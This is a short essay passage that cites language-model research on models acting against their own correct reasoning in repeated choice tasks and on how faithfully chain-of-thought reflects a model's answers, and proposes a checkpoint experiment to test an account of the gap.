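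Evidence from language models fits Alexander's prediction better. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) had models choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. A good strategy sometimes tries options that the agent knows little about. One model reasoned correctly about the strategy 87 per cent of the time. When it did, it still chose the option with the best results so far in 58 per cent of cases, and the option its own calculation favoured in only 21 per cent. Further training on its own reasoning narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its choices, as Alexander would expect.

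This looks like weakness of will, but it could be a simpler failure to connect the result of a calculation to the choice that follows. Written reasoning doesn't always control what a language model does. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. When they don't change, the model may have settled on its answer without using the reasoning, in which case no reflex is overruling a planner.

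To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could save copies of a model at several stages of training and record which action each copy picks without reasoning. They could then let each copy reason and look at the cases where it acts against its own conclusion. If Alexander is right, those actions should match the copy's quick choices much more often than its other mistakes do, and later copies should act against their conclusions less often.
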